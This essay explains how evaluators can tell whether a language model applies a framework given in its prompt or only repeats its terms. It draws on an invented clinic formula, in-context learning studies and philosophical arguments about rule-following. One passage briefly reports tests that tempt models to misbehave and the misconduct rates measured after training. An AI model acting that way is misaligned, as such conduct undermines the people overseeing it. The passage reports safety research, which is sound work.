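# Telling whether a language model has adopted a reasoning framework or only copied its vocabulary

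## What it means to give a model a framework

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developer trains it on a very large body of writing, and this training sets the billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine which words the program produces after which others. Further training makes it answer questions and follow instructions. The text that a person or company then gives the model is called the prompt. A prompt can be just a question, or it can also include documents, instructions about tone, and rules for the answer.

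People often give a language model a set of rules, such as a hospital's admissions policy, a statute or a moral theory, and then ask about a particular case. The model usually answers in the terms of that material. It is harder to tell whether the material also determined the answer, because the model may have reached it from what it learned in training and only worded it in the new terms. Evaluators, the researchers and companies that test models, need a way to tell the difference.

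A *framework* is a set of principles and rules of inference that determines answers in cases it does not mention. Examples include a tax code, Kant's ethics, and the rules of an invented board game. A list of twenty approved answers is not a framework, because it provides no way to answer a twenty-first question. An evaluator can test a model's use of a framework by asking about a case the text never discusses, because the evaluator can still work out what the answer should be.

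### How a prompt changes what a model does

A prompt leaves the model's weights as they were, and yet it can change the model's behaviour a great deal. Researchers call this in-context learning. Dong, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on In-context Learning*, define it narrowly, as learning a task from a few demonstrations, which are worked examples placed in the prompt. In their notation the model receives a context *C*, made up of an optional instruction and some examples with their answers, and then a question *x*. It gives every candidate answer *y* a score *f* that depends on both, and its prediction ŷ is the candidate with the highest score:

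ŷ = argmax over *y* of *f*(*y*, *C*, *x*)

Suppose *C* contains a framework. If we remove the framework and ask the same question again, a different candidate may score highest. The model's *default answer* is the answer it gives to the same question without the framework in the prompt.

Few frameworks reach a model through demonstrations alone, so the narrow definition leaves out a lot. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) counts as in-context learning any case in which earlier text helps a model predict later text, which includes instructions, explanations and assigned roles. The paper also notes that a model may often be recovering a task from its training when it appears to be learning one from the prompt, which has complicated experiments on in-context learning.

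### An invented clinic

Imagine a clinic (an invented one) with a single free place and two people who want it. The clinic ranks claimants by a score that it calls weight, which has nothing to do with the weights inside a model:

weight = years waited × 2^(earlier refusals)

A's condition is urgent. A has waited one year, and the clinic has never refused A, so A's weight is 1 × 2^0 = 1. B's condition is mild, but B has waited two years and the clinic has refused B once, so B's weight is 2 × 2^1 = 4. The formula ignores urgency and gives the place to B. Without the formula, the ordinary answer would be to treat the urgent case first, and the example assumes the model would choose A by default.

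The clinic could give a model this framework in several forms. The shortest is the stated one-line rule. An essay would be longer and add the reasons, for instance that every refusal is a burden the clinic imposed, so each one ought to double the strength of a claim. Reasons can settle cases that a formula leaves open. If a claimant once turned down a place the clinic had offered, the formula doesn't settle whether that counts as an earlier refusal. The essay's reasons imply that it doesn't, because the clinic imposed no burden.

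Or the clinic could show the model a few past decisions and leave it to infer the rule. This is risky because the decisions may fit more than one rule. If the person chosen each time had also waited longest, the decisions would fit an ordinary queue as well as the formula, and a model could infer the queue without misreading the examples.

In practice, developers combine these forms. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the company's public document on how its models should behave. The document contains firm rules, defaults that users can override, lists of considerations to weigh in unclear cases, and short examples. Most of the examples pair an acceptable answer with an unacceptable one near a difficult boundary.

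An even simpler method is to name a framework without stating any of it. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) does this for moral dilemmas, with a prompt that casts the model as a scholar of one theory (Kantian, utilitarian, virtue ethics, care ethics or social contract), describes the dilemma, and instructs the model to resolve it "strictly through the framework of" that theory. The model has to rely on its training for what the theory holds. Assigning a role is also a fairly weak way to steer a model. *Prompt Governance?* (2026), a review of research on standing instructions to models, reports that developers rely on roles to set goals and expected behaviour, but that some studies find a role has minimal influence on the content of the response.

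### Uptake, vocabulary copying and recall

*Uptake* means the framework given in the prompt determines the model's answers, including its answers to new cases. *Vocabulary copying* means the model uses the framework's terms, but something else determines its answers, very often the default. *Recall* means the model applies a framework it already had from training, and the prompt only triggers its use.

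Recall is easy to mistake for uptake because the model is applying a framework, and may be applying it well. Recall is enough for a user who wants a Kantian analysis of a dilemma. Recall fails when the framework in the prompt resembles a familiar one but differs from it. A model that received the clinic's formula under the heading "triage" might rank the claimants by urgency, as triage normally does, and give the place to A. Its explanation might be competent, but it would describe a system the clinic does not use.

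To rule out recall, an evaluator needs frameworks that cannot have been in the model's training data. For *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), domain experts produced such frameworks by inventing them (for example, the whole legal system of a fictional country, with precedents), altering real material such as scientific definitions, or drawing on very obscure or very recent sources. The benchmark has 1,899 tasks across 500 contexts. GPT-5.1, the best of ten models, solved 23.7% of the tasks with the context in the prompt, but the same model solved less than 1% without it. Nearly all of its correct solutions must therefore depend on the text in the prompt, which is good evidence that a model can take up unfamiliar rules.

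The unsolved three quarters are harder to interpret. A task counts as solved only if the response meets every item on its rubric, the grader's list of criteria, and the average rubric has 16.6 items. A response can apply an invented statute correctly and still fail because of its layout, and about 35% of GPT-5.1's failures had format errors. Dou and colleagues found that 55.3% of GPT-5.1's failed responses ignored something in the context and 61.5% misused something in it, with many doing both. In the clinic example, a model that ignored the formula and a model that misread the waiting times could both choose A, but only the first would be giving its default answer.

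Such scores also go out of date quickly. *Ask Before You Answer* (2026) cites 28.1% as the best reported result on the same benchmark. GPT-5.1 was again the model, but with an added procedure that extracts the requirements from the context, checks the draft answer against them and repairs the draft. On a separate benchmark for following long instructions during multi-step work, *HANDBOOK.md* (2026) reports that no model passed more than 25% of trials in June 2026. Claude Fable 5, released shortly afterwards, passed 36.2%.

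### Four replies to one case

A model given the clinic's formula and the facts about A and B can reply in four ways, because it can choose either claimant and can word its reply in either the formula's terms or plain words.

| Wording | Choice | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Framework terms | B | "B's weight is 4 and A's weight is 1. The place goes to B." |
| Framework terms | A | "Taking years waited and earlier refusals into account, A's claim carries the greater weight. The place goes to A." |
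| Plain words | B | "B has been waiting longer and has already been sent away once. Give it to B." |
| Plain words | A | "A needs treatment now and B can manage without it for a while. Give it to A." |

A reader who looks only at wording will credit the two replies that mention weight and mark down the two that don't. That reader is right about the calculation that ends in B and the plain appeal to A's need, but wrong about the other two replies, which is the accuracy expected from guessing. The reply that mentions "the greater weight" and then chooses A uses the formula's vocabulary but gives the default answer. The plain reply in favour of B never uses the word "weight", but it reaches the formula's verdict on the grounds that the formula makes relevant.

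Looking at the choice works better here, but it isn't enough either. B has also waited longer than A, so an ordinary queue would give B the place too. A third claimant, C, who has waited three years and has never been refused by the clinic, would separate the two rules. C's weight is 3, so the formula would still rank B above C, while a queue would put C ahead of B. One correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the model has adopted the framework, and it is weaker the more other rules would have given the same answer.

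The framework and the default must also disagree about the case. Had the clinic refused A three times, A's weight would be 8, the formula and the appeal to urgency would both favour A, and the model's choice would not show which of them it had used. Each test item in *When Context Misleads* (2026) contains demonstrations that follow one rule and a question to which a different, real-world rule applies. The researchers record the answer under each rule beforehand and keep only items where the two differ. A program then classes each response as matching the demonstrated rule, the real-world rule or neither. That test counts the real-world answer as correct, whereas the clinic case calls for the framework's answer, but the same sorting would work equally well for frameworks. It also separates confused responses from the rest, so an evaluator does not count them as defaults.

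The clinic example stipulates that the model would choose A by default, but with a real model, an evaluator has to find the default answer by asking the question without the formula. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) shows how a reasonable guess about the default might be wrong. Across medical cases that set four principles of bioethics against one another, all 11 models in the study favoured justice most, and within justice they disproportionately favoured equal distribution. Allocation according to need can lead to a different recommendation, particularly where patients are few and very ill. An evaluator who assumed that these models favour the sickest patient could have mistaken many default answers for effects of the prompt.

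Real models also give replies that combine a framework's terms with an answer the framework doesn't support. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025) gave leading models moral dilemmas under ten ethical prompts and counted how often the answer conflicted with the explanation. The rate was highest, at 14%, under deontology, the family of theories on which some acts are wrong whatever their results. The prompt's rules often included a ban on harming innocents, but the models switched to weighing consequences when the stakes rose. Under the utilitarian and virtue prompts, the rate stayed below 6%. These figures are only a rough guide to vocabulary copying, because an explanation that bends the framework to suit the default answer doesn't conflict with that answer and so isn't counted.

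### Why developers need to know

Developers cannot anticipate every case a model will meet, so they give models principles and explanations and hope the models will reason from them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, did this in January 2026 with the constitution it announced in *Claude's new constitution*. The document replaced a list of standalone principles with an account of the reasons behind them, because the company wants its models to apply broad principles in novel situations.

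A constitution of that sort has much of its effect during training, where it changes the weights, and this makes uptake harder to check. If a framework is in a prompt, one more query without it gives the model's default answer, but if it was used in training, finding that answer takes a second model that never had the framework. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports comparisons of roughly this type. Training a model on examples of good conduct in situations that tempt it to misbehave reduced its rate of misconduct in similar tests from 22% to 15%. When the researchers rewrote the same examples to include deliberation about values and ethics, the rate fell to 3%. A much smaller set of examples, in which the model advises a user who faces a dilemma, produced the same improvement although it looked quite unlike the tests.

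Those experiments measured conduct, so better wording alone cannot explain the gain. The result with the advice examples is what one would expect if the model had learned principles that carry over to new cases, but another explanation is possible. Anthropic also suggests that training on part of a character may bring out the whole of it, and a model could behave better for that reason without deriving anything from the principles it states. OpenAI similarly warns that its own models can produce the right outputs in training through unintended causes, and may then behave wrongly in situations the training did not cover.

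## What would count as adopting a framework

OpenAI's warning that right outputs can have unintended causes applies to prompting as well as training. A model can give the verdict a framework implies in every case an evaluator tries, yet reach those verdicts by a method that will fail on the next case. Philosophers who study the moral judgments of language models distinguish *performance*, which is producing acceptable outputs, from *competence*, which is producing them because of the considerations that make them acceptable. "You can perform well but not understand," the philosopher Joshua May told UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of the University of Alabama at Birmingham.

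In that literature the right considerations are the morally relevant ones, but for a framework in a prompt, they are whatever the framework makes relevant, good or bad. The invented clinic's formula ignores urgency, so a model that gives the place to the sicker patient may well be showing ordinary moral competence, but it isn't applying the formula. Researchers have paid much less attention to how well models apply a framework they are given. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers on the ethical competence of language models. Most compared verdicts with a supposed ground truth, and few tested whether anyone could steer a model toward a different ethical framework.

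Linguists, following Noam Chomsky, use "competence" and "performance" differently. Competence is an underlying capacity, and performance is how someone uses it on one occasion, often imperfectly. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), gives the example of a child who fails a test about other people's false beliefs only because she doesn't understand how the question is worded. Her performance understates her competence, whereas May worries about performance that overstates it.

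Both errors happen with language models. *Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture* (2026) argues that researchers mostly check whether models share human moral priorities and seldom check whether they can apply a moral norm. RIET Lab, which wrote the paper, then built a small benchmark that tests whether models can apply a principle to a situation step by step, and twelve frontier models scored low on it. Follow-up experiments showed that a large share of the low scores came from the output format and the framing of the task. A wrong answer is therefore ambiguous too, and an evaluator should rule out trivial causes before concluding that a model ignored its framework.

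### The facsimile problem

May is a co-author of a paper that Haas and colleagues, a group from Google DeepMind and several universities, published in Nature in February 2026. They call the main obstacle to testing competence the *facsimile problem*. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) explains it as the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. Applied to frameworks in general, the argument has four steps:

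1. Texts that use the terms of well-known frameworks are common in training data.
2. A program that has learned to predict text can reproduce the wording of such texts, and often their verdicts, without applying the framework.
3. A program that does apply the framework will produce much the same text.
4. So fluent use of the terms does not show which of the two programs an evaluator is dealing with.

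The first step is clearly true of Kant and of utilitarianism, and false of a rule somebody invented last week. Even for a new rule, though, the training data will contain thousands of texts in which someone applies some other rule to a case, so a model can imitate the way people write when they follow a rule, even one it has never seen. For the second step, Haas and colleagues rely on the point, summarised in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026), that nothing in a model's architecture guarantees that the process behind a moral output has the structure of the reasoning it appears to reflect. Since the lack of a guarantee doesn't show that this structure is absent, the conclusion is only about evidence, and a particular model may still apply the framework whose vocabulary it uses.

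Imitating a framework should differ in some way from adopting it, or the distinction wouldn't matter. According to *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), an imitation may lack stable underlying commitments. Some models show signs of this. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) uses the term "moral ventriloquism" for models that produce the language of mature moral reasoning under every kind of prompt, sometimes while making choices that don't fit it.

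According to UAB Reporter, Haas and colleagues propose exposing imitation with questions that are new to the models and designed to keep them from guessing what the questioner wants to hear. Their example involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes a half-brother. *Moral evaluations*, a set of Stanford class materials by Moore and Gottlieb, gives a similar pair of cases. A husband is infertile, and his father agrees to help the couple have a child. In one version, the father insists on sex with the wife and asks her to hide it from her husband. In the other, he donates sperm through a licensed clinic, with everyone's consent and full disclosure. Either way, the husband would be raising his own half-sibling. A model that reacts to the resemblance to incest might condemn both versions, while one that responds to consent and deception would distinguish between them.

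Haas and colleagues also want evaluators to run the same scenario in different wordings and formats. They cite a case where models gave opposite answers to the same questions depending on whether they had to choose from multiple options or write a brief open reply. They also want evaluators to be able to swap details in each scenario, some morally relevant and some not. For example, protecting a surprise party usually makes it fine to lie to a spouse, but the day of the week makes no difference. In the clinic scenario, an extra refusal should be able to change who gets the place, but the day of the week should not.

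They also note that morality varies across cultures, and suggest an international effort to write culturally specific evaluations. This is mostly not a problem when testing whether a model has adopted a framework. The clinic's formula gives the place to B in every country, so an evaluator can check the model's answer even if nobody agrees that the formula is fair.

*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* follows the same programme by a different method. Argumentation theorists have catalogued common types of argument, each with its own critical questions. The paper uses those questions to challenge the steps of a model's argument, on the expectation that an imitation of reasoning will fail when someone questions a specific inference. That expectation is reasonable but may be wrong, because training data contain many examples of people defending their arguments under questioning,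 and a model could imitate a good defence too.

### Understanding a theory, as philosophers and psychologists describe it

The problem of telling whether someone grasps principles or only knows the right sentences is older than language models. In 2005 the philosophers of science Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks proposed that a theory is intelligible to scientists, in a given context, if they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, "without performing exact calculations" (as given in Krenn, Pollice and colleagues, 2022, *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*). A phenomenon can then be understood if there is an intelligible theory of it.

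Krenn and colleagues motivate this criterion with an imagined oracle that correctly predicts the result of every experiment. They point out that scientists would be glad to have it but would still want to know how the predictions come about and to have a feel for what follows in concrete situations. They chose this criterion over its rivals because an observer can apply it by looking at outcomes, without first working out what goes on in the scientist's head. *Technological Understanding* (2025) describes the ability this criterion requires as a skilled recognition of consequences, and adds that a theory's intelligibility depends partly on the skills of those who use it. *Understanding Biology in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) connects the same ability with predicting what would happen in counterfactual cases.

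Someone who grasped the clinic's formula in this sense would see several unstated consequences of the one-line rule before doing any arithmetic. One refusal raises a claimant's weight as much as doubling the wait. The clinic can't keep refusing the same person for long, because that person will soon outrank everyone who has only waited. A claimant who arrives today has a weight of zero, whatever else is true of them.

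De Regt and Dieks's criterion fits language models imperfectly. A model may recall a famous theory's characteristic consequences from textbooks. A model that multiplied out the formula correctly for every pair of claimants, but could not describe the general pattern, would fail the criterion. It would still count as a case of uptake, because its answers would depend on the framework in the prompt. Recognising consequences is therefore good evidence of uptake, but uptake doesn't require it.

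One criterion from psychology is which problems a person treats as similar. In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices* (1981), Michelene Chi, Paul Feltovich and Robert Glaser asked people to sort physics problems. Novices grouped the problems by the objects in them, such as springs or inclined planes, while experts grouped them by the principle that solved them, such as the conservation of energy, even when the objects had nothing in common. An evaluator could similarly ask a model to sort clinic cases. Separating knee patients from heart patients would follow surface features, while grouping the cases in which a refusal outweighs a longer wait would follow the formula.

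In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues hid morally important features among irrelevant details, and several models did worse than people at picking them out. Ordinary test questions would miss this weakness because they already highlight what matters. Snoswell and colleagues found that the vast majority of studies use prepared scenarios of this kind.

### Whether any behaviour could settle the matter

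All these criteria rely on behaviour, and some philosophers have long denied that behaviour could ever be enough. John Searle argued in 1980 that no amount of behavioural success shows that a machine understands. Two other arguments bear more directly on whether someone is following a rule.

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block imagined a machine whose programmers have stored every sensible conversation up to a certain length. Each time a person types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and prints the next line. It would pass any conversational test of that length, but Block thought it no more intelligent than a toaster, because the programmers had done all the thinking in advance. So two systems can behave identically even if only one is working out its answers.

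The table would be far too big to build for all possible conversations, but it is practical for the clinic. If waits run from 0 to 20 years and refusals from 0 to 10, there are 21 × 11 = 231 kinds of claimant and 26,565 pairs of different kinds. Any laptop could store the right answer for each pair. But somebody would first have to work out those answers with the formula, and nobody has done that for a rule invented after the model's training. Block's machine is therefore a serious worry when the framework is Kant's ethics, which has two centuries of worked cases in print, but much less of one when the framework is new.

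Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) raises a problem that testing on new cases doesn't remove. Suppose a person has never added numbers as large as 57. That person's past sums all fit addition, but they also fit "quaddition", which matches addition for smaller numbers and gives 5 whenever either number is 57 or more. The past sums therefore don't show which rule the person was following. Likewise, a model's answers about claimants who waited up to ten years would fit both the clinic's formula and a rule that follows the formula up to ten years and goes by urgency after that. A test with a twelve-year wait would rule out the second rule, but not one that departs from the formula at fifty years.

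Both arguments apply to people. A table could reproduce any human clerk's record, and because that record is finite, it fits endlessly many rules. Managers still tell good clerks from bad ones by trying varied cases and seeing which explanations still fit. Evaluators can do the same with the explanations they have some reason to expect: an ordinary queue, triage by urgency, or a misreading of the exponent. The remaining alternatives are rules like quaddition, which no one has any reason to suspect. Evaluators can't prove which rule a model follows, but some bodies of evidence are still much better than others.

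The comparison with clerks is somewhat too generous to models. A manager who generalises from ten good decisions relies on a lot of background knowledge about how people learn rules and how they go wrong, and evaluators have much less of that knowledge about language models. A model has also been trained on far more text than a clerk has read. It seems fair to ask for more varied evidence from a model than from a person, but of the same kind.

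A model's internal activity can also provide evidence. Van Duijn and colleagues distinguish what a model does, what information its internal activity encodes, and whether the model causally uses that information. Researchers test causal use by altering the activity and seeing whether the answer changes. This kind of test would immediately expose Block's table. But it would not satisfy Kripke, who argued that facts about a mechanism also don't determine which rule it follows, because any mechanism is finite and can malfunction. Such tests are also rare, partly because they require access to a model's weights.

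### Pattern matching and imitated reasoning

People who work on language models disagree more about what these systems do than about scepticism in general. Højer (2025) argues in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* that they are statistical pattern matchers. He describes a model as a function that takes a text and returns a probability for each possible next word. Training pushes those probabilities toward the regularities of the training data, and nothing in the training objective enforces logic. On his account, a model that appears to reason is reproducing regularities that happen to resemble inference.

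Højer then offers a way to measure the resemblance. Let *t* be a change to the text that preserves its logic, such as a paraphrase. The model is approximately invariant under *t* if

V(κ(·|*x*), κ(·|*t*(*x*))) ≤ ε

where V is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two predictions give to any set of next words. If a model answers "B" with probability 0.9 and "A" with probability 0.1, and after a paraphrase the figures are 0.7 and 0.3, the distance is 0.2. A second condition concerns conclusions. If *y* follows from *x* by some rule, the model should produce it nearly always:

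κ(*y*|*x*) ≥ 1 − δ

An ideal reasoner would have ε and δ of zero, and real models fall short by varying amounts. Højer warns that good scores would show only that the model is stable. The first condition is weak by itself, because a model that ignored the clinic's formula and always chose the urgent case would be stable under paraphrase. The second is harder to satisfy by accident, at least when the conclusion differs from the default answer.

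Shao and Cheng (2025), in *CoT is Not True Reasoning*, make a similar case about the text that models write before answering. They argue that telling a model to think step by step constrains it to imitate the form of reasoning it has seen. They reserve "true reasoning" for a process that combines known rules in new ways, handles abstract symbols, grasps cause and effect, stays consistent, and generalises to problems with a different structure. Their paper is theoretical, but they predict that a model able to add three-digit numbers by imitating the carrying of digits would probably fail at arithmetic in a radically unfamiliar notation, because it can't derive the rules from first principles.

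Read strictly, the prediction covers only rules the model must derive for itself. If it also covers unfamiliar rules stated in the prompt, the benchmark of invented frameworks by Dou and colleagues is evidence against it, because GPT-5.1's successes there depended on rules that appeared only in the prompt. Those successes were too few to show robust generalisation, but imitation of familiar texts doesn't easily explain them.

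Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, agree with sceptics that models imitate people thinking out loud, lack grounding in the world and reason in a brittle way, but reject the conclusion that models don't reason. They argue that reasoning can be purely behavioural if it is the ability to solve problems or produce new information by one's own intellectual capacity. Unlike parrots, models use their own intermediate text and find and correct mistakes in it. Children also learn much of their reasoning by copying others before they understand the principles behind it.

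Recent results in mathematics give this view some support. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* reports that in May 2026 an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question, in one attempt. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, does not deny such results, but suspects that models reach them by "approximate retrieval", something between pattern matching and reasoning. Nobody had written this proof before, however, so the retrieval would have to be very approximate to produce it. Kambhampati thinks models do so well in mathematics partly because a program can check their answers during training. Few moral or legal frameworks allow such a check, so success in mathematics may not carry over to them.

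Much of the disagreement is over which word to use. Both camps expect models to succeed often and fail in odd places, and evaluators need to know where those failures are. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, told Quanta Magazine that we want a system to apply an algorithm reliably whether or not we call it reasoning. Whether a model has moral competence also depends on the definition. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* observes that current models lack moral competence if the term requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others. May, whose definition requires less, also doubts that they have it yet.

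### Standards that people would also fail

Shao and Cheng's five marks would exclude many people on an ordinary day. Kempt and Lavie object that most people usually don't reason like Aristotle or Newton, and that it is odd to give models problems that most people couldn't get through without mistakes either. One of Moore and Gottlieb's students asked whether we could prove moral competence in humans if we held them to the standard proposed for models. Van Duijn and colleagues describe this as a known bias, in which researchers dismiss a capacity because it falls short of a standard that people would also fail to meet. They add that human participants often get instructions and practice trials, while models answer without them.

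The remedy is to give people and models the same task and compare how badly each fails. Van Duijn and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4 had to decode a simple cipher. It succeeded 51% of the time when the hidden sentence was likely English and 13% when it was unlikely, although the rule was identical. People have the same weakness and miss typos in predictable sentences, but Van Duijn and colleagues judge the gap to be much larger than a robust grasp of the task would allow. Newer reasoning models do much better, though the probability of the answer still affects them. Some failures have no obvious human counterpart, such as when a model defines a concept correctly and then misapplies it in a way that no person who could give the definition would.

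### Uptake as a matter of degree

The cipher result also shows why adoption shouldn't be defined as yes-or-no. GPT-4 was using the rule, since it could hardly have decoded the unlikely sentences otherwise, but something else was also influencing its answers. A framework in a prompt competes with the model's default answer in much the same way. Adoption is therefore a matter of degree, measured by how much the model's answers depend on the framework's content.

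Suppose a model decides 100 new clinic cases. Without the formula in the prompt, it happens to choose the claimant the formula favors in 40 cases, and with the formula it does so in 90. That is a net gain of 50 cases out of a possible 60, or about 83%. A model that went from 40 to 45 would have made only about 8% of the possible gain, no matter how often it used the word "weight".

The gain alone doesn't show that the *content* made the difference. The prompt might merely have suggested that refusals matter a great deal. So the evaluator changes the formula and keeps everything else, including the heading and the term "weight":

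new weight = years waited + earlier refusals

Claimant D has waited one year, and the clinic has refused D three times. Claimant E has waited five years without a refusal. Under the original formula, D's weight is 1 × 2^3 = 8 and E's is 5 × 2^0 = 5, so D gets the place. Under the new formula, D's weight is 4 and E's is 5, so E gets it. A model whose answers depend on the formula should switch from D to E. A model that has only learned that refusals matter will probably keep choosing D. The more often it does so across such pairs, the lower its uptake.

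## What models take from the wording and the content of a prompt

Replacing the clinic's formula and checking whether the answers change to match is one way to find out which part of a prompt an answer depends on. Researchers have run similar tests on much simpler prompts since 2021. They take a prompt that works, corrupt one part of it, such as the instruction or the answers in the examples, and measure how far accuracy falls. If it hardly falls, the model probably wasn't relying on that part. In the earliest experiments, surprisingly few parts seemed to matter, but larger models soon gave different results.

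### Recognising a task and learning one

Suppose a prompt contains a few film reviews, each with the label "positive" or "negative", and then a new review without a label. A model may recognise this as sentiment classification, which it met countless times in training, and label the new review as it would have done anyway. Or it may work out from the examples which kind of review goes with which label. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, call these *task recognition* and *task learning*. If a model relies on recognition alone, its prediction satisfies

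p(*y* | *x*, pairs) = p(*y* | *x*, inputs, labels)

Here *x* is the new review and *y* is a possible label. On the left, the model has each review paired with its label. On the right, it has the same reviews and labels but not the pairing. The equation means the pairing makes no difference, so wrong labels would work as well as right ones.

Task recognition corresponds to recall, and task learning is closer to uptake. The match isn't exact, because Pan and colleagues' terms describe learning from examples rather than stated rules, and because linking reviews to labels is much easier than deriving a verdict on a case nobody mentioned.

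There is reason to expect models to rely heavily on recognizing tasks from their training. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, proved that if training text is a mixture of many hidden tasks, a model can pick up those tasks efficiently from examples in a prompt. In that setting, the model is identifying a task more than learning it. The proof covers tasks that were in the mixture, so it doesn't establish what happens with a rule invented after training.

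Golchin, Surdeanu and colleagues (2024) found in *Memorization in In-Context Learning* that demonstrations in a prompt bring out memorised training data, even without their labels. When models performed better with demonstrations than without them, performance correlated very strongly with the amount of memorised text that appeared. The correlation doesn't show that the memorised text caused the improvement, but an evaluator who illustrates Kantian ethics with textbook cases has reason to suspect that they mostly bring out memorised textbook material.

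### Random labels, misleading instructions and invalid reasoning

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested six models on 26 datasets, though they tested the two largest, including the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, on only six of those datasets. Each prompt contained 16 demonstrations. When the researchers replaced the correct labels with random ones, nearly all the models lost 0 to 5 points. The average loss was 2.6 points on classification tasks and 1.7 on multiple choice.

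Other changes lowered performance more. Demonstrations made from unrelated text lowered it by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups, and replacing the real labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the models predicted labels directly. So the models seem to have learned from the demonstrations what sort of text to expect and which answers to choose between, but to have relied on their training for the link between text and answer. If we showed the clinic's past decisions to a model of that kind, it would learn that the cases concern a waiting list and that the answer is the name of a claimant, but it would still choose between claimants as it did before.

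Min and colleagues report exceptions, such as a dataset of financial news on which random labels lowered one model's score by nearly 14 points. They still suggest that in-context learning may fail on any task where the model did not learn the link between inputs and answers in training. They expect instructions to have the same limit, helping a model recover an ability but not teaching it a new one. GPT-5.1's successes on the invented rules in Dou and colleagues' benchmark are evidence against this as a general claim.

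*Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?* (Webson and Pavlick, 2021) tested whether models learn a task faster when the instructions describe it correctly. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and each prompt joined the two sentences with one of more than 30 templates. Good templates asked whether the first sentence justifies the second. Misleading templates asked about something else, for example whether the text was sports news. Irrelevant templates inserted an unrelated remark, such as one about boiling bonito flakes for too long. Models learned as fast with irrelevant templates as with good ones, and often as fast with misleading ones.

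This experiment is weaker evidence about prompting than it looks. It fine-tuned most of the models on the labelled examples, so it measured how quickly they trained. Only GPT-3 received its examples purely in the prompt. With 16 of them, it did about equally well with good, misleading and irrelevant templates, but the examples also showed what the real task was. A person who read 16 correct answers about whether one sentence follows from another, each with a question about sports news attached, would probably start ignoring the question too.

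Instructions without examples make a fairer test. In that condition, only the instruction-trained T0 models scored much above chance. The smaller ones did about as well with some misleading templates as with good ones. T0++, which was trained on the most datasets, distinguished between every kind of template, though Webson and Pavlick thought it still did too well with the misleading ones. The choice of answer words, such as "yes" and "no", also affected the models' performance much more than the meaning of the template did.

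In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) made the reasoning in a prompt's demonstrations invalid. In one arithmetic problem, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The valid demonstration adds 32 and 42 to get 74, then subtracts 35 to get 39. The invalid version starts with the sister's 10 extra chocolates, adds 35 to get 45, then subtracts an unexplained 6 to get 39. The researchers altered every demonstration in this way and gave OpenAI's text-davinci-002 a sample of 800 school maths problems. In other conditions, they shuffled the steps or made them irrelevant.

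| Reasoning in the demonstrations | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None, answers only | 15.4% |
| Valid | 48.5% |
| Invalid | 39.5% |
| Steps in a shuffled order | 23.1% |
| Steps unrelated to the question | 11.0% |

Demonstrations with valid reasoning raised the score by 33.1 points, and those with invalid reasoning raised it by 24.1, about 73% as much. The model did not copy the invalid demonstrations' mistakes, and when it got a problem right, its steps were nearly always sound. Evidently, it could already do the arithmetic and used the demonstrations as a guide to the form of a good answer, which had to stay on the subject and proceed in order.

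That helps when a user makes a mistake in an example, but much less when the framework itself looks like a mistake. The clinic's decision for B looks wrong to a reader who expects urgent cases to come first, and a model might silently correct it.

### Larger models and flipped labels

Random labels make a poor test of uptake because, unlike flipped labels, they contain no rule for a model to adopt. When labels are flipped, so that every positive review in the prompt is labeled "negative" and every negative review is labeled "positive", a model that follows the demonstrations will give the opposite of its default answer.

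*Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (Wei and colleagues, 2023) tested models on six two-label tasks, with 16 demonstrations per label and the labels flipped. Answers were scored against the original labels, so guessing would score 50% and always giving the flipped label would score 0%. Small models mostly stayed at or above 50%. The original GPT-3 fell to about the level of guessing, which means the demonstrations could cancel its default answers but not reverse them. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it gave the flipped answer more than three times in four.

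Pan and colleagues found a similar effect of size by replacing the labels with arbitrary numbers. Across 16 datasets, they compared correct labels, random labels and numbers:

- Random labels leave a model only task recognition. Accuracy was roughly flat across model sizes, and even a GPT-3 model with 350 million parameters beat guessing by about 10 points after eight demonstrations.
- Numbers force a model to learn the pairing. Accuracy rose steeply with the size of the model and the number of demonstrations. With 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 model did as well with numbers as with ordinary correct labels.

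The performance gap between prompts with correct labels and prompts with random labels also widened as models grew. Min and colleagues' result therefore applied mostly to smaller models and familiar tasks, and within about a year it no longer held in general.

How much the larger models learned is open to dispute. A model that labels positive reviews "1" may only be renaming a distinction it already makes, and Pan and colleagues concede that what they call task learning could be an advanced form of recognition. In *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) raise a similar doubt based on experiments. They found that models can learn such labels only when the data has not shifted from their training data, so this ability may not be evidence that a model can learn a new task. They also gave a small model examples of mathematical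 functions unlike any in its training. According to their analysis, the model picks a function it already has that gives a low error on the examples.

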